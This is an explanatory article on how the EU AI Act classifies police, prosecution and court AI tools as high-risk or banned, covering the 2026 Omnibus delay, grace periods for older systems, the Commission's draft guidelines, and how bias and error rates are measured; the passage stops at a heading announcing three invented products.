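# The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for police and court AI, and their effect on how developers treat bias

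## What does the AI Act mean by a high-risk system, and when do the rules apply?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers software that police forces, prosecutors and courts use to assess people or evidence, such as a program that estimates how likely a convicted person is to offend again. The Act classifies many of these uses as "high-risk", and developers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias in them, prevent it and correct it. These duties start on 2 December 2027, because an amending law of July 2026 delayed them by sixteen months.

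### A product-safety law for software

The Act's design comes from EU rules on goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The recitals (the numbered reasons that open an EU law) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) tie the high-risk rules to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for putting products on the market. Under that scheme, legislators write general requirements, and European standards bodies turn them into technical detail. The manufacturer checks the product against the requirements, in some cases with an outside body, then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark before selling it. National authorities monitor the market afterwards and can order a faulty product off it. The procedure for a high-risk AI system, such as one that produces risk scores, is roughly the same, with the software company as the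 manufacturer.

Product-safety rules fit police and court AI less well than they fit household goods. The person burned by a faulty toaster is usually its owner, but a faulty risk score harms a suspect or defendant who did not buy the software and had no say in its use. Discrimination law, which continues to apply alongside the Act, typically starts from that person's complaint. The Act starts by regulating the product before anyone uses it on a suspect.

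Most AI systems fall outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including some forms of crime prediction. High-risk systems come next, and companies may sell them if they meet the Act's requirements. Systems at the third level have only transparency duties. For example, chatbot users must be told that they are talking to a machine. The Act imposes no requirements on the rest, which the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts at 85% of AI systems, an estimate made while the Commission was preparing its proposal.

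An AI system can be classed as high-risk under Article 6(1), which concerns AI in regulated products such as medical devices, or under Article 6(2), which covers uses listed in Annex III. Police and court systems fall under Article 6(2) because law enforcement and the administration of justice are two of the eight areas in Annex III. "High-risk" is therefore a legal category that doesn't depend on measuring the individual tool. A risk score can be classed as high-risk without evidence that it has hurt anyone, and good test results do not take it off the list. Listing a use also does not authorise it. Annex III covers police uses only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other EU or national law, so a police force still needs a legal basis for what it does with the software.

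The legislators gave special attention to police use of AI because it involves "a significant degree of power imbalance" and may lead to surveillance, arrest or loss of liberty, according to *Recital 59* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They added that a system with poor training data or too little testing may single people out in a discriminatory way. For courts, they cited the right to a fair trial and the risks of bias, error and opacity.

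### Who carries the duties

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system, in short, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording of this and the Act's other definitions.

The *provider* is the person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, even if the system is free. The *deployer* is the person or body that uses the system under its own authority. If a company licenses a risk score to a police force, the company is the provider and the force is the deployer. A force that builds a tool for its own use is both. Most of the high-risk duties, including the main ones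 on bias, fall on the provider, who controls the design and usually the training data.

A system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use, as shown in the provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales statements. This definition helps determine which systems are high-risk, because Annex III repeatedly refers to systems "intended to be used" for something. A search program for publishers is outside the list, but the same program may be covered if its provider markets it to judges for legal research. If a provider rules out a use in the manual but promises it in a brochure, it has a weak case for arguing that the system isn't covered.

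The Act's term *law enforcement authority* covers more than the police. It means any public authority competent to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute criminal offences or to carry out criminal penalties, and any other body to which national law gives such powers. The definition covers prosecutors and, on its wording, prison services. Annex III lists courts separately, as judicial authorities.

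Article 3 takes two further definitions from other EU laws. *Profiling*, defined in the General Data Protection Regulation, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, for example to predict behaviour, reliability or movements. A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard that a recognised standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A provider with no such standard to follow must devise a solution and describe it in detail in the technical documentation.

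### Bias and error rates

Article 3 does not define bias. In testing, bias means a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people or in how often it makes errors about them. Such a difference may or may not be unlawful discrimination.

The phrase "how often it errs" needs care. In an invented example, a program scores 1,000 people from each of two groups and flags some as likely to re-offend, and somebody later finds out who did.

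| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Re-offended, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Re-offended, not flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Did not re-offend, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Did not re-offend, not flagged | 400 | 760 |
| **False positive rate** | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |
| **False negative rate** | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 200 = 20% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |

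The *false positive rate* is the share the program flagged among people who did not re-offend. The *false negative rate* is the share it missed among people who did re-offend. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who went on to re-offend.

A vendor could truthfully tell the police that a flag is equally reliable in both groups because 80% of the people flagged in each group re-offend. A defence lawyer could also truthfully say that a person in group A who will not re-offend is four times as likely to be flagged as such a person in group B. Both use the same data, but the vendor's figure is a share of everyone flagged, while the lawyer compares shares of those who did not re-offend. The false positive rates differ here because half of group A re-offended, compared with only a fifth of group B. Calling a system "unbiased" therefore means little without naming the measure.

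### When the duties start

Article 113 of the Act sets the dates when its rules apply. Eight of the nine bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The ninth, on AI-generated non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the transparency duties and enforcement of the rules then in force both started on 2 August 2026.

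The Annex III duties were also due that day. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI or the Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

As of December 2026, none of the Act's high-risk duties on bias apply yet. A company can sell a police force a new risk score without breaking the Act's high-risk rules, even if it has not examined the training data for bias. The company and the police force must still comply with the Act's bans and with data-protection and discrimination law. The Omnibus also allows providers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to test for bias before the deadline.

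In recital 40, the European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late standards, common specifications and other guidance, and to delays in setting up the national authorities that will supervise the rules. They argued that keeping the August date would have put the start of the rules at risk and raised costs without good cause. Cooley, a law firm, says companies would have had to demonstrate compliance before the benchmarks for it were final.

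The argument about standards is strong on bias, because developers cannot tell from a duty to examine data for "possible biases" how much testing is enough. The argument about authorities reflects less well on those who made it. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate these bodies, and the Omnibus in effect extends everyone's deadline because some governments missed theirs. According to Recital 2, simplification should not lower the level of protection the Act aims at. That is fair for the bias duties themselves, which survive, but it does little for a person whom the police score in the sixteen months between the old date and the new one.

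The new start date is fixed, and Article 113 does not make it depend on finished standards. Under Recital 40, the Commission should have guidance and other support ready "in due time". If the standards are late again, the duties will begin without them unless the legislators change the law a second time.

### Systems already in use

Police forces and courts will not replace all their software in December 2027, so the treatment of older systems matters at least as much as the headline date. It is also where published summaries go wrong. On the wording of Articles 111 and 113 as amended, the position is this:

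| System | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| Annex III model new to the market or to service from 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Older model whose design changes significantly after that date | From the change |
| Older, unchanged model intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Older, unchanged model for private users only | No date |
| AI component of a listed EU database, in place before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

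The cut-off for an "older" system used to be 2 August 2026. The amended Article 111(2) refers instead to "the date of application of Chapter III", which is ambiguous because different parts of Chapter III apply from different dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), also from a law firm, takes it to mean 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Recital 39 of the Omnibus supports that reading, because it describes the rule as one for systems marketed before "the relevant provisions" apply. The delay therefore means that systems launched between August 2026 and December 2027, which would have had to comply from their first day, now count as older systems. A vendor who launches a police tool in November 2027 has until August 2030 to bring it into line, while a competitor who launches a month later must comply from launch.

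The grace period applies to a system's type and model, not to each copy. Under Recital 39, if a provider has lawfully placed one unit on the market before the cut-off, it may market further units of the same model without extra obligations as long as the design stays the same. A provider could therefore supply a risk-scoring tool that one police force bought in 2026 to a second force in 2029 without having tested it for bias under the Act.

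A significant change in design ends the grace period early. A recital of the original Act, which the law firm Mishcon reproduces, equates this with "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines. That definition depends on whether the provider foresaw the change in the initial conformity assessment, the check that precedes marketing, but older systems never had one. It is therefore hard to tell from the text whether, for example, retraining an old risk score on newer arrest data counts as a significant change. For software that its makers update regularly, the answer could decide whether the duties start in 2027 or 2030.

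The 2030 date for public authorities causes the most confusion. The better reading is that it applies only to older systems, because the heading of Article 111 limits the article to systems already on the market or in service, and Article 113 has no exception for public authorities. On this reading, the date makes the rule stricter, since an unchanged old system in private use may never have to comply, while one intended for a police force must comply by 2 August 2030. A new police system gets no extension. Cooley, however, presents 2030 as a new, extended deadline that replaces August 2026 for all high-risk systems public authorities are to use. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) does not mention any limit to older systems in its entry either. The confusion may come from the sentence in Article 111(2) that sets the date, which begins "In any case" and does not repeat the limit.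 The Omnibus changed that paragraph's cut-off for what counts as an older system, but left the 2030 date as it was. The European Commission's answers to the public still use the old 2026 cut-off and give 31 December 2030 as the date for public authorities.

That last date applies to a separate group, the AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, migration and criminal justice, which are set up under the laws listed in Annex X. The databases include the Schengen Information System, through which police and border guards share alerts; Eurodac, which holds biometric data on asylum seekers and irregular migrants; the Entry/Exit System for travellers from outside the EU; and ECRIS-TCN, which shows which member states hold criminal convictions of non-EU nationals. Components in place before 2 August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply. This is the longest grace period in the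 Act, although the people in these databases are largely foreigners with few means of contesting an error. The Omnibus did not change this cut-off, so it now falls four months before the Annex III duties begin. A high-risk component that enters service in those four months seems to come under the public-authority rule instead, and would have to comply by August 2030, sooner than the older components.

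## Which police and court uses are high-risk?

Annex III is a closed list, so a police or court tool whose purpose is not listed is generally not classed as high-risk, even if it could do serious harm. Point 6 lists five law enforcement uses, point 8(a) covers AI that helps judges decide cases, and point 1 covers biometric tools such as face recognition. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses under set conditions without putting the whole law through Parliament again.

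### The Commission's draft guidelines

Each entry in Annex III is only a few lines long, and several are ambiguous. The fullest commentary is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which goes through the entries and classifies example systems as high-risk or not. The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, a page on the Commission's help site for companies and authorities, reproduces the police examples but omits most of the commentary.

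The European Commission's guidelines are not binding. The Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still start from the Commission's examples, so a provider that departs from one should be ready to explain why.

The guidelines are also still a draft. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, the Commission was expected to produce them by 2 February 2026 but published them on 19 May. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) reports that the public could comment until 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's blog post, says the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but SRD Rechtsanwälte found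 no formal timetable. No final text seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The draft came out two months before the Omnibus took effect and still gives the old cut-off date for systems already in use. The Commission will have to change at least that date, and it may change some of the examples below.

### The five police uses in point 6

All five entries apply to tools that the provider intends for law enforcement authorities, for others acting on their behalf, or for EU bodies that support them.

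Point 6(a) covers tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. One example from the European Commission is a domestic-violence score that uses the victim's statement, police reports, earlier incidents, restraining orders and social-services records to estimate how much danger someone is in. Another example is a tool that looks for people at risk of trafficking, using signs such as their age, missing papers or travel with an unrelated adult.

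Protective tools like these are in the same class as lie detectors. Their main danger is missing people at risk, because police who trust a low score may withhold protection from someone who needs it. The false negative rate therefore matters most here. If a domestic-violence score missed a larger share of the at-risk women in one ethnic group than in another, it would leave that group less safe, even though no one had accused its members of anything. False alarms also do harm, because they can lead to surveillance, unwanted welfare checks and stigma.

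Polygraphs and similar tools fall under point 6(b). A polygraph records heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and skin conductivity while a person answers questions, and the examiner infers from the readings whether the answers are true. The European Commission counts a tool as similar if it is used to detect deception from the voice, eye movements, pupil size, brain activity or body language. One of its examples is software that judges how credible a suspect's answers are during an interrogation by analysing micro-expressions, which are very brief facial movements.

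This entry does not imply that lie detection works. The Commission cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, a related technology, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The same concern applies to reading deceit from a face. If a developer trained the software mostly on people from one culture, it might more often mistake nervous suspects from another culture for liars, and an interrogator could not easily tell.

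Point 6(c) concerns tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence during a criminal investigation or prosecution. The European Commission includes software that checks whether CCTV footage or a phone recording is a deepfake, or that looks for forged signatures or altered documents. It also includes programs that assess the credibility of witnesses and informants, for example by checking whether their statements are consistent and fit the verified facts, and how accurate their information was in past cases.

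The high-risk category for tools that evaluate whether evidence can be trusted includes both deepfake detectors, which examine files, and software that scores a person's credibility. It does not include software that only sorts, searches or translates evidence. A deepfake detector may make more errors on some faces or voices than on others, and a biased credibility score may lead the police to believe one group of witnesses less readily than another.

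Reoffending scores, such as the invented one in the error-rate table above, come under point 6(d). This entry covers tools that assess the risk of a person offending or reoffending "not solely on the basis of the profiling" of people, and tools that assess personality traits or the past criminal behaviour of individuals or groups. The words "not solely" are there because the Act bans some crime predictions based on profiling alone. In the Commission's view, a score avoids that ban when it supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

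In the European Commission's examples, those facts come from an arrest or a conviction:

- Police calculate a reoffending score for young suspects soon after detaining them, and use it alongside other information to decide what to do with them.
- Probation officers use a tool that evaluates a prisoner's criminal record, behaviour and progress during the sentence when they advise on parole.
- A prison predicts reoffending from earlier convictions, violence inside the prison or socio-economic data.

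The Commission's commentary on this entry contradicts itself. The Annex lists assessing past criminal behaviour as one of the uses that make a tool high-risk. In the draft, the Commission first treats it as an exclusion, so that a tool assessing only past criminal behaviour would fall outside 6(d), but then says that any one of the uses in 6(d) is enough. The second reading fits the Annex better. Under the first, a provider could argue that a score based only on criminal records was outside 6(d), although those records partly reflect whom the police chose to stop and arrest.

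Point 6(e), the broadest of the five entries, covers the profiling of people while authorities detect, investigate or prosecute crimes. It applies to tools that pick possible suspects or other persons of interest out of a larger group. In one of the European Commission's examples, a program examines registered sex offenders in the neighbourhood after a child goes missing, including their movements and the kinds of children they abused before. In another, a program monitors online posts and flags users as possible extremists based on their language, posting patterns and contacts.

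Profiling always concerns individual people, so a police analyst who studies how a type of fraud usually works is not profiling anyone, but software that applies the resulting pattern to named people to see who fits is profiling them. A false positive can be especially harmful at this stage because the tool may draw police attention to someone who was not previously under suspicion. That person may also never learn that the tool flagged them, and so have no chance to challenge it.

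### Who counts as law enforcement

The five entries in point 6 apply only if a tool is used by or for a law enforcement authority. The European Commission applies the Act's definition of such an authority according to what a body does, whatever its name, so an authority with mixed powers counts only for its criminal work. The table shows how the draft guidelines treat the main users.

| User of the tool | Status |
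|---|---|
| Police, public prosecutors, probation, parole and prison services | Law enforcement authority |
| Criminal court | Law enforcement authority and judicial authority |
| Customs office investigating smuggling as a crime | Law enforcement authority |
| Customs office making routine checks on imports | Neither |
| Private laboratory that the police ask to examine evidence in a case | Acts on behalf of law enforcement |
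| Accounting firm looking for money laundering because the law obliges it to | Neither |
| Expert whom a court appoints and instructs | May act on behalf of the court |
| Lawyer or expert working for one of the parties | Neither |

A private body acts on behalf of an authority if the authority has delegated part of its work to that body or asked for its support in specific cases. Without this rule, a provider could sell a suspect-scoring tool only to a police contractor and claim that no law enforcement authority was meant to use it. The accounting firm's findings may lead to a criminal case, but the firm is meeting its own legal duty rather than acting on behalf of an authority.

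The EU bodies in point 6 include Europol, which supports national police forces; Eurojust, which brings together prosecutors and judges from different countries; and the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes crimes against the EU budget. Frontex, the EU's border agency, may count when it does law enforcement work. Intelligence services mostly fall outside the Act, which does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. A tool intended for both the police and an intelligence service is still high-risk, and its provider must meet the requirements, but the intelligence service has no duties as a deployer.

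The table includes criminal courts even though Annex III covers courts separately in point 8. The European Commission counts judicial authorities acting in criminal matters as law enforcement authorities. The Act defines a law enforcement authority in the same words that the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data-protection law for criminal justice, uses to define a "competent authority", and the Commission wants the two terms to have a consistent meaning. On this reading, a reoffending score for criminal courts falls under 6(d), and a score that estimates the risk of further domestic violence to help a judge decide on a restraining order falls under 6(a).

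This double status closes a possible gap. Point 8(a) covers help with facts and law, and a prediction of what a defendant will do next is arguably neither. If courts were only judicial authorities, a provider that sold a reoffending score only to courts might claim that no entry covered it, even though the same score would be high-risk if a probation service used it. That difference would make little sense, because the defendant's liberty is at stake in both cases.

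The Commission's reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "law enforcement", and the Court of Justice could reject it. Even if it did, many scores used in court would probably remain high-risk, because a judge who consults a score when deciding whether the law allows a defendant's detention is using it to apply the law to the facts, as point 8(a) describes.

### Tools that help judges decide

Point 8(a) covers AI that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret the facts and law of a case, and to apply the law to the facts. The Annex joins these two activities with "and", but the European Commission considers either one sufficient. The entry applies to both civil and criminal cases. It also covers arbitration and other out-of-court dispute resolution if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

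The clearest example is a system that analyses the facts and the parties' submissions, finds the applicable law and drafts all or part of the judgment. A system that drafts small-claims decisions is also high-risk, even though the cases are simple and the sums low. The same applies to a system that reads the facts of a case, selects precedents and suggests how they apply. Language models can do all of these things, and the entry contains no exception for them.

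In the Commission's view, a legal search tool is not high-risk if it simply lists decisions that match the keywords or area of law a judge enters. It becomes high-risk when it chooses precedents by analysing the facts of the case, because it is then doing part of the judge's reasoning. The distinction is sensible, but an ordinary software update may turn a search engine that a court has already bought into a high-risk tool that suggests which precedents matter.

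Providers cannot avoid the entry by dividing a product into harmless parts. The European Commission describes a system for courts with many similar claims. One part extracts the facts and groups the cases, another finds similar decisions and their reasoning, and a third proposes text for the new decision based on earlier outcomes. The first part might fall outside the high-risk rules if a court used it alone. Together the parts can influence the outcome of a case, so the Commission assesses them as one system. Text based on earlier outcomes can also repeat any bias in them.

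A judicial authority is essentially an independent body with the power to decide cases. The term covers courts and special tribunals, but not the offices that manage court buildings and budgets, or regulators such as data-protection authorities. Public prosecutors normally fall under point 6, but they may also count as judicial authorities, depending on how independent they are under national law and what they use the system for.

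Lawyers are outside point 8(a) because they act for their clients and not for the court. A deepfake detector intended for prosecutors is high-risk under point 6(c), while one intended only for defence lawyers is outside both points, even if the two work identically. The difference follows from the legislators' concern with the state's power over the individual. A judge who has to weigh competing results from the two detectors in a criminal trial may find that the Act required only one provider to test for bias.

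### Face recognition and other biometrics

Police also use tools covered by point 1, which applies to private users too. Point 1 lists three uses of biometric data, which is data obtained by technically processing a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as the face, voice or way of walking.

Under point 1(a), *remote biometric identification* means establishing who someone is, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. A typical case is software that compares a burglar's face on CCTV with police photographs. The European Commission says this use is listed partly because errors can lead to biased results and discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age or disability, among other grounds. A one-to-one check, such as comparing a driver's fingerprint with the one stored on their identity card, is *verification* and is not high-risk.

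Whether identification is "remote" depends more on the person's involvement than on distance. A search with a fingerprint from a crime scene can count as remote, since the person who left it takes no part. If officers photograph an arrested suspect during standard custody procedures and search a database with the picture, the Commission considers the suspect actively involved and the system not remote. This distinction is weak with regard to bias, because the suspect may have little choice about the photograph, and the software could be the same program, with the same error rates, that another officer uses on CCTV images.

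The Act bans live face recognition by police in public places, with narrow exceptions. The excepted uses are high-risk, as are later searches of recorded footage. Under Article 26(10), police who make a targeted search of recorded footage for a suspect or convicted person in an investigation must request authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They must request it before the search or within 48 hours of starting.

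Police need no such authorisation for the first identification of a possible suspect if it rests on objective facts linked to the offence. The European Commission distinguishes this initial identification, where police want to know who the person on the footage is, from a targeted search, where they already have a suspect and want to know where that person went. Authorisation therefore comes too late to prevent a wrong match when the software first links an unknown face to a name. At that stage, protection depends largely on the system's accuracy and on a rule that police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

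*Biometric categorisation*, in point 1(b), means sorting people into groups by their biometric data. It is high-risk if the system infers a sensitive characteristic from those data. The Act bans systems that infer race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data, so the European Commission considers ethnic origin, health and genetic data the important categories left for the high-risk rules. It will be hard to distinguish race, which the ban covers, from ethnic origin, which the high-risk rules cover. Age and sex are not on the list of sensitive characteristics, so a system that infers only those is not high-risk under this entry.

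This matters when police search footage for someone who fits a witness's description. The Commission gives the example of a search for a slim woman in her mid-thirties with light skin, dark hair and brown eyes, and accepts that such a search can be biometric categorisation. It does not explain whether filtering by skin colour amounts to inferring ethnic origin, which would make the search tool high-risk. If filtering does not amount to that, police could use software to sort people by skin colour without the provider having to test for bias under point 1.

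Point 1(c) covers *emotion recognition*, which means inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. The European Commission's police example is a body-worn camera that analyses a person's walk, posture, movements and face, and flags "aggressive posture" to warn the officer of a possible fight. Since the camera infers anger, it is an emotion recognition system. Bias in the system could have immediate physical consequences, because an officer who sees the warning may approach the person differently or reach for a weapon sooner. A lie detector that uses fear as a sign of deceit may fall under both this point and 6(b).

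Some police tools overlap with point 7, which covers migration, asylum and border control. A lie detector intended for immigration officers falls under 7(a), but one intended for law enforcement authorities in the same setting falls under 6(b). Border systems that process faces or fingerprints can also fall under point 1 if they meet its conditions.

### Why a human decision does not change the classification

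In the European Commission's view, a system can be high-risk even if its score only supports a decision that an officer or judge makes. Classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and having a person make the final decision does not change that purpose. In the example of the detained youths, the system is high-risk although the authorities consider the score alongside other information and decide for themselves.

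Article 14 already requires human oversight for high-risk systems. If oversight also removed a system from the high-risk class, a provider could meet that one requirement and escape all the others, including those on bias. There is also a practical reason, which the Commission gives in its discussion of lie detectors at borders. People tend to rely too heavily on a machine's output, which is known as automation bias. An officer who sees "high risk" on a screen may read the rest of the file in that light, and may find it hard to justify releasing the suspect if something later goes wrong.

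The Act makes an exception, the *filter*, for listed systems that do only minor or preparatory work. Whether a system qualifies can depend on the human role, because a tool that only organises a file leaves the assessment to the person who reads it. But a provider cannot use the filter for a system that profiles people. In the Commission's view, domestic-violence scores and the reoffending scores that criminal courts use both involve profiling.

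## Which uses are banned, and which escape the rules?

The high-risk class lies between practices that the Act bans and tools on which it imposes no bias duties. A small change in design or purpose can move a police tool from one group to another. Police may not use a tool for a banned practice, however accurate it is. If the Act imposes no bias duties on a tool, police may use it even if nobody has tested it for bias, as long as other laws allow it.

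### Crime prediction from a profile alone

Article 5(1)(d) bans selling or using AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or on assessing personality traits and characteristics. Recital 42's examples of such characteristics are nationality, place of birth, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The legislators reasoned that the state should judge people on their actual behaviour.

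The Act bans crime predictions about individuals that are based "solely" on profiling. *Red lines under the EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, stresses that crime prediction as such remains legal. Short summaries tend to omit "solely", which makes the ban look much broader than it is. Ireland's Department of Enterprise, for example, lists the banned practice as "profiling individuals for prediction of criminal activity", which would cover most reoffending scores.

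The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) explain when a score is no longer based "solely" on a profile. The clearest case is a score that supports a human assessment already based on facts about a crime, which normally means the police have a reasonable suspicion. Other information can also take a system outside the ban, but it must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so a vendor cannot avoid the ban by adding a token field to a profile-based score.

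In the Commission's example of a banned use, police predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. In its example of a permitted use, a judge uses a tool to help decide whether to detain a person before trial for a serious offence. The tool is trained on criminal histories in similar cases and on factors such as age group, social behaviour, income and employment. Apart from the criminal histories, the inputs in the two examples are much alike. The main difference is that the accused person is before the judge because of evidence about a particular crime.

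A police force could therefore lawfully run a model on an arrested man but not on his brother, who isn't suspected of anything. The evidence against the man justifies assessing him, but it does not make his income or age group a fairer basis for the score, so the bias duties matter for scores that pass the "solely" test.

The Commission also thinks the ban likely covers a police tool that rates children's risk of future violence or property crime based on their links to other people. In its example, a child can get a higher score because a sibling or friend has one, and the police then register and monitor the child.

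An officer's approval does not exempt this kind of score from the ban, because the officer's own assessment must already rest on facts about a crime. The Commission points to the Court of Justice's 2022 judgment in *Ligue des droits humains*, on software that screens air passengers' booking data for links to terrorism and serious crime. The court required staff to review each match individually by objective criteria, to catch false positives and prevent discrimination.

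The ban applies to predicting crimes by people but generally not by companies, and it excludes administrative offences such as petty traffic violations. It can apply to a private firm that predicts crime for the police or because a law requires it to, but not to one that profiles customers only to protect its own business. Because the ban concerns crimes that have yet to happen or may be under way, software that looks for the person behind a past crime is more likely to count as high-risk profiling under point 6(e).

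One of the high-risk examples is hard to reconcile with this. The European Commission places a tool that flags social media users as possible extremists under point 6(e), although it predicts their future behaviour and nothing in the example suggests that the police already suspected them. The Commission explains why the tool is not *social scoring*, a separate banned practice, but does not discuss the ban on crime prediction. A provider could argue that extremist affiliation is not in itself a crime, but that argument is weak if the flag in practice forecasts terrorist offences.

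### Bans on biometric tools

Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through *untargeted scraping*, which means collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. The ban protects privacy more than equal treatment, but it limits the databases that police can search. While the Commission was preparing its guidelines, AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, urged it to delete a proposed definition of a face database. The group feared that the face search companies Clearview AI and PimEyes could escape the ban by claiming to store web addresses or biographical details but no images.

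Article 5(1)(g) bans inferring race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, but the ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorising biometric data in law enforcement. Without the exception for labelling, developers who label test images by ethnic group to compare error rates might risk breaking the ban.

The exceptions to the ban on live face recognition by police in public places, in Article 5(1)(h), serve three purposes, according to the European Commission:

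- searching for missing people or for victims of three specific serious crimes;
- preventing an imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying people suspected or convicted of certain serious crimes, which Annex II of the Act lists.

Police also need a basis in national law and, except in urgent cases, prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. Software that tracks people without biometric data, for example by following a red scarf or a blue jacket through a station, falls outside both the ban and the high-risk entry on remote identification, even if it leads officers to the same person as biometric identification would.

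### Police tools outside Annex III

Many police tools match none of the listed uses, and their providers need no exemption. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems give these examples, among others:

| Tool | The Commission's reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|
| Crime map | Predicts where and when crime is likely, not who will commit it |
| Crime-linkage tool | Groups similar incidents into a possible series without naming a person |
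| Number-plate reader | Identifies vehicles, not people |
| Gunshot detector | Responds to sounds |
| Detector of unusual movement | Looks for running, raised arms or a fighting stance without identifying anyone |
| Ballistic matching | Compares marks on a bullet with a database without judging whether evidence is reliable |

Excluding ballistic matching from the high-risk rules adds little risk of bias, because the marks on a bullet contain no information about anyone's ethnic origin. With gunshot detectors, the main risk of unequal treatment probably comes from where police install the sensors, and testing the software would not reveal it.

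The other exclusions are harder to defend. The European Commission describes crime-linkage tools that use suspects' physical traits and socio-demographic indicators along with the time, place and method of each crime. If witnesses or officers recorded biased descriptions, such a tool could group crimes wrongly and lead detectives to look for the wrong kind of person. The Commission also warns that number-plate data can later reveal people's travel patterns. A program that used those patterns to assess drivers as possible suspects would be profiling them, and would no longer be excluded.

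The example about movement is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that a body-worn camera that flags "aggressive posture" is high-risk emotion recognition. A provider could describe almost the same software as detecting a fighting stance and say that it infers no emotion. Both versions could misread a person whose disability affects how they move, but only the provider of the high-risk version would have to test for that.

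Image enhancement is also outside point 6(c), because it helps experts examine evidence and does not evaluate its reliability. But a program that sharpens a blurred face may have to estimate the missing detail, and if its estimates are less accurate for some groups, the errors may carry over into the identification that follows.

### The filter for minor tasks

A tool may match an entry in Annex III and still leave the high-risk class through the filter in Article 6(3). The provider must show that the system's purpose meets at least one of four conditions:

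- **It performs a narrow procedural task.** Software may sort exhibits into photographs, videos and documents before an expert checks whether they are genuine.
- **It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.** Software may flag contradictions in a finished report, but it may not put forward a materially different conclusion.
- **It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** Software may show that a decision differs from earlier ones in similar cases, but it may not replace or influence the completed assessment without proper human review.
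- **It performs a preparatory task.** Software may index or search a file before someone assesses the case.

The European Commission considers that these conditions replace a general test of risk, so a provider that meets one of them does not also have to prove that its system is harmless. But the provider must read the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. For example, a system that ranks documents or labels them "useful" and "less useful" does more than a narrow procedural task, and a system that recommends an outcome in a specific case does more than prepare the decision.

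Under the last paragraph of Article 6(3), a system that profiles people cannot escape the high-risk rules by meeting any of the four conditions. Predicting how people will behave counts as profiling, but sorting them by age or height does not necessarily count, because it need not involve evaluating anything about them.

Victim scores, reoffending scores and suspect-finding tools nearly always profile people, so the exemption is of little use to their providers. It matters more for tools that handle evidence or court files, and for clerical software used alongside a score. A tool can also lose the exemption by profiling the people who make decisions. In one of the Commission's examples, this happens to a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions, because it also evaluates the recruiters.

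The provider decides whether the filter exempts its system. It must record its reasons, including why the system does no profiling, and register the system, although register entries for police tools are not public. If the provider is right, none of the high-risk duties apply to it or to the police. A provider whose product falls outside Annex III, such as a crime map, need not record or register that conclusion, so outsiders have less to check.

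### National security

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the whole Act, including the bans in Article 5. The exclusion depends on the purpose, regardless of who carries it out, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence service. A security service could therefore score people's risk of terrorism based only on their personal traits without breaking Article 5, though other law might still forbid it.

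The national security exemption covers only systems used exclusively for that purpose. According to the European Commission, the Act can still apply when an intelligence service with police functions uses a system to investigate crimes. But terrorism is both a crime and a threat to national security, and if a government labels a project as purely national security, regulators can't examine it. Amnesty International (2023) called on legislators to keep national security within the Act, but they exempted it.

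### Three invented products

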